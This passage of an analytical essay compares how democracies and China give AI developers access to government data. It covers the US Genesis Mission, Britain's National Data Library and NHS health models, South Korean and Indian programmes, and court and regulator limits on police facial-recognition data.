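A company has to win a contract to use Chinese police video, which makes the video more like Celera's database than like Landsat. The Chinese study estimates what a company gains from having better access than its competitors, but not what those competitors would have made with the same video. The genome study suggests that this lost work could be considerable.

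The usual argument for exclusive access is that nobody will pay to collect data that competitors can use for free. That argument is weak for street video, because police would film the streets anyway, but stronger for labelling and cleaning the video, which cost money and are of little use to the police.

Publishing data may produce the most innovation overall without giving the country that paid for them any particular advantage, which is a drawback for a government that wants a national lead. For example, Canadian and Australian mining companies could buy the same Landsat images as American ones. Recent programmes in democracies mostly compromise by publishing harmless records and restricting sensitive or valuable ones to approved users.

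### The Genesis Mission

The largest of these programmes is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Nextgov's *White House launches Genesis Mission to spur AI with federal assets* (2025) reports that agencies may work with companies and universities, and that the energy secretary must identify the most useful federal data. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes a central platform that will provide controlled access to prepared datasets.

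By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had agreed to contribute data, money or facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to combine its health records with genetic data from volunteers in the Million Veteran Program to train models that detect disease earlier. Health researchers will combine long-running studies of patients with the environmental agency's chemical measurements to look for causes of chronic disease. NASA and the Department of Energy will analyse more than 150 petabytes of space data. That is about a tenth of China's official total for AI datasets, although bytes are a poor measure of usefulness in both cases.

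NASA already publishes much of its archive, so the programme mainly adds computing power and better data preparation. Preparing the data is a large job. The department's 17 laboratories and 28 research facilities share a fast network but use dozens of different login systems, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The new American Science Cloud is supposed to make these sites work as a single system.

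Each laboratory will still decide who can use its data. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) lists data-use agreements between laboratories and with outside partners among the main unsolved problems, along with the risk that harmless datasets could reveal something secret when combined. China's National Data Administration faces similar reluctance to share, so data silos are a problem for elected and unelected governments alike.

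So far the programme has more projects under way than finished products. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. One will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models trained on it can help scientists design hardier crops. The department has also announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research whose parameters will be free to download. In August 2026 it was still inviting laboratories, universities and companies to contribute training data for this family of models, and each contributor could propose its own terms.

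Eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). More companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 projects. If the companies can reuse what they learn from federal data, the programme could favour insiders much as a police contract does. Releasing models openly would reduce that advantage.

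The programme may also compete for funding with the research that produces its data. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports were right, the department would be analysing old experiments partly with money that would have paid for new ones.

### Britain's library and its patient records

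Britain has a separate programme, the National Data Library, for data that anyone can use. The science ministry's update, *National Data Library* (DSIT, 2026), reports more than £100 million in funding for the programme and lists AI development among its aims. When the library opened in June 2026, it offered only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026).

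Much of the UK's National Data Library is a redesign of data.gov.uk, which has listed public datasets since 2010. The Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library* describes new collections of popular data and a manual for officials, and acknowledges navigation and data errors in the older directory. Most of the material has a licence that lets companies reuse it.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, tested how useful such data would be for AI by building its own version from more than 100,000 public datasets. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that the test raised serious doubts about whether the data were ready. Simperl, the institute's research director, writes in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* that official datasets are so fragmented that AI agents avoid them and take figures from less reliable websites.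 A government can therefore publish a lot of data and still have little influence on which data models use.

Officials' incentives limit data sharing within government more than the law does. Global Government Forum interviewed 12 heads of British ministries, and several agreed that officials hold back less because of the law than because sharing seems risky and brings them little reward. Chinese officials have the same incentives.

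#### 57 million patients and 400,000 volunteers

Britain's most valuable data for AI are probably its health records, because the National Health Service (NHS) treats almost everyone. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a model trained on the records of 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The records covered more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. Foresight learned to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word.

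The records and the trained model had to stay inside a secure NHS computer system. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. These rules prevent a company from leaving with an algorithm trained on public records. Chinese police contractors may have gained so much because they could do this.

NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' representatives objected that it used records GPs had shared for Covid research. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the team's later paper contains no results, because the researchers had not asked for any to be cleared for release before the pause. medConfidential campaigns for patient confidentiality and is strongly critical of the project, but its objection is serious because outsiders cannot judge whether the model works if no results left the secure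 system.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, who had agreed to let researchers use their records. The model predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models that each cover one disease. The researchers also tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

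Foresight had about 140 times as many patients as Delphi-2M, but Delphi-2M had its volunteers' consent and an independent test. Relying on consent has drawbacks. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than the average Briton, so a model may learn less about the people who most need care. Delphi-2M's records would also include only about four patients with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, compared with about 570 in Foresight's.

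The government is now trying to make health records easier to use while keeping these controls. Its new Health Data Research Service (HDRS) should be fully operational by December 2030, Computer Weekly reports. In December 2026 the service announced £7.2 million for 11 projects, including one that links 750,000 heart scans to patients' other records (HDRS, *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026). Approved researchers will analyse the data in secure systems, so companies may benefit from the findings without holding the records.

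### South Korea and India

South Korea supplies public data directly to developers of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, including SK Telecom and LG, to build national language models, and offered them processors and training data. The data include material that the government buys or commissions for the teams to share, such as broadcast video. The ministry then began dropping teams after each round of tests. An older public website, AI Hub, offers free labelled Korean speech, text and images, but mostly to Korean users.

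This arrangement is less open than Landsat but more open than Celera, since many domestic companies can use the data and foreign ones usually can't. It makes sense for a language with far less text online than English. But the national teams also depend on outside material, such as Nvidia's public datasets and other developers' open models. Korean public data may improve the models' Korean without determining how well they write code or prove theorems.

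India launched AIKosh, a public platform for datasets and models from ministries, universities and companies, in March 2025. By early 2026 it listed thousands of datasets. Its Indian-language data are probably the most useful for general models, because many of those languages have hundreds of times less text online than English. Registered users can download much of the material, but some contributors set their own conditions.

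The Indian company Sarvam released two language models in early 2026, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The government had given it access to subsidised processors, which probably helped more than the data on AIKosh. The number of datasets on AIKosh, as on China's open platforms, is a poor measure of how many developers trained on them.

### Police and border photographs

Democracies also hold the kind of data that the Chinese studies focus on. In 2021 South Korean journalists revealed that the justice ministry had let private companies use about 170 million photographs of travellers to develop face recognition for airports. The ministry had not asked for the consent of the travellers, who included Koreans and foreigners.

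In 2022, South Korea's privacy regulator decided that immigration law allowed the ministry to use the photographs this way, because the system was for immigration checks. It fined the ministry 1 million won, less than $1,000, for failing to disclose that it had outsourced the work. The decision limited reuse mainly by tying it to the original purpose, so a company could not rely on the decision to train a product for shops. The case shows that a democracy can give companies access to a huge collection of faces without consent and face only a small penalty.

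British courts have imposed stricter limits. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. The system immediately deleted the facial data of anyone who did not match the list, so it did not accumulate that data for training. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued the force, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its use of the system was unlawful because the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

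The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The supplier would not reveal what data it had used for training, because it considered them a commercial secret. The ruling meant that police could not simply trust a supplier's assurances. It did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under revised rules.

In the United States, NIST tests companies' face recognition software on police mugshots without releasing the photographs. Companies can learn where their software fails, but they cannot train it on the mugshots. The tests help buyers choose good software and encourage competition, although developers gain far less from them than they would from the photographs themselves.

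### How the two kinds of government compare

Autocracies have the clearest advantage in collecting data without people's consent. Chinese police can install cameras across a city and connect them to identity records with little risk that a court will stop them. Democracies collect such data too, but residents can sue, regulators can investigate and newspapers can make the programme public. These checks matter most for large collections of video, which are also the most useful for recognising faces in the street.

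China's rules on reusing government data differ from those of democracies more in practice than on paper. Chinese law now forbids contractors to use police video for unrelated work, but the police who enforce the rule are also the contractors' customers. In Britain, the NHS did not give even its computing suppliers access to patient records. A Chinese contractor may therefore gain more from sensitive data than a British one. Democracies have the advantage with data they can safely publish, because any company can use it, including companies that officials would not have chosen.

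People's trust in whoever collects their data affects how complete the data are. In 2021, after the NHS announced a plan to collect GP records centrally, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health records in a single month. The government then shelved the plan. About one in 20 patients in England has now opted out. If they were a random group, losing their 5 per cent of the data would raise a model's reducible error by only about 1.6 per cent, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.3. But if people with HIV or mental illness opt out more often, the model will be worse for those patients.

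An autocracy can avoid losing data to opt-outs by not giving patients a choice, but it can't force them to be honest with their doctors. Someone who fears that the police can read medical records may not mention drug use or may avoid the clinic.

Neither system guarantees reliable statistics. In 2023 Britain's statistics office suspended its main employment figures because the survey behind them was voluntary and fewer than a fifth of the people contacted were answering. The office disclosed the problem publicly, so anyone training a model could take it into account. In the same year China stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after the rate reached a record 21.3 per cent, and resumed months later with a new method that left out students. It was harder for outsiders to judge whether this change was an improvement or a way to hide bad news.

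Some of the data advantage that autocracies appear to have comes from good administration. Denmark and South Korea, both democracies, have national identity numbers and health systems that cover almost everyone, so they can link records across a person's life. In the United States, also a democracy, patients' records are spread among thousands of hospitals and insurers. A country that wants better health data could learn more from Denmark's record-keeping than from China's street surveillance.
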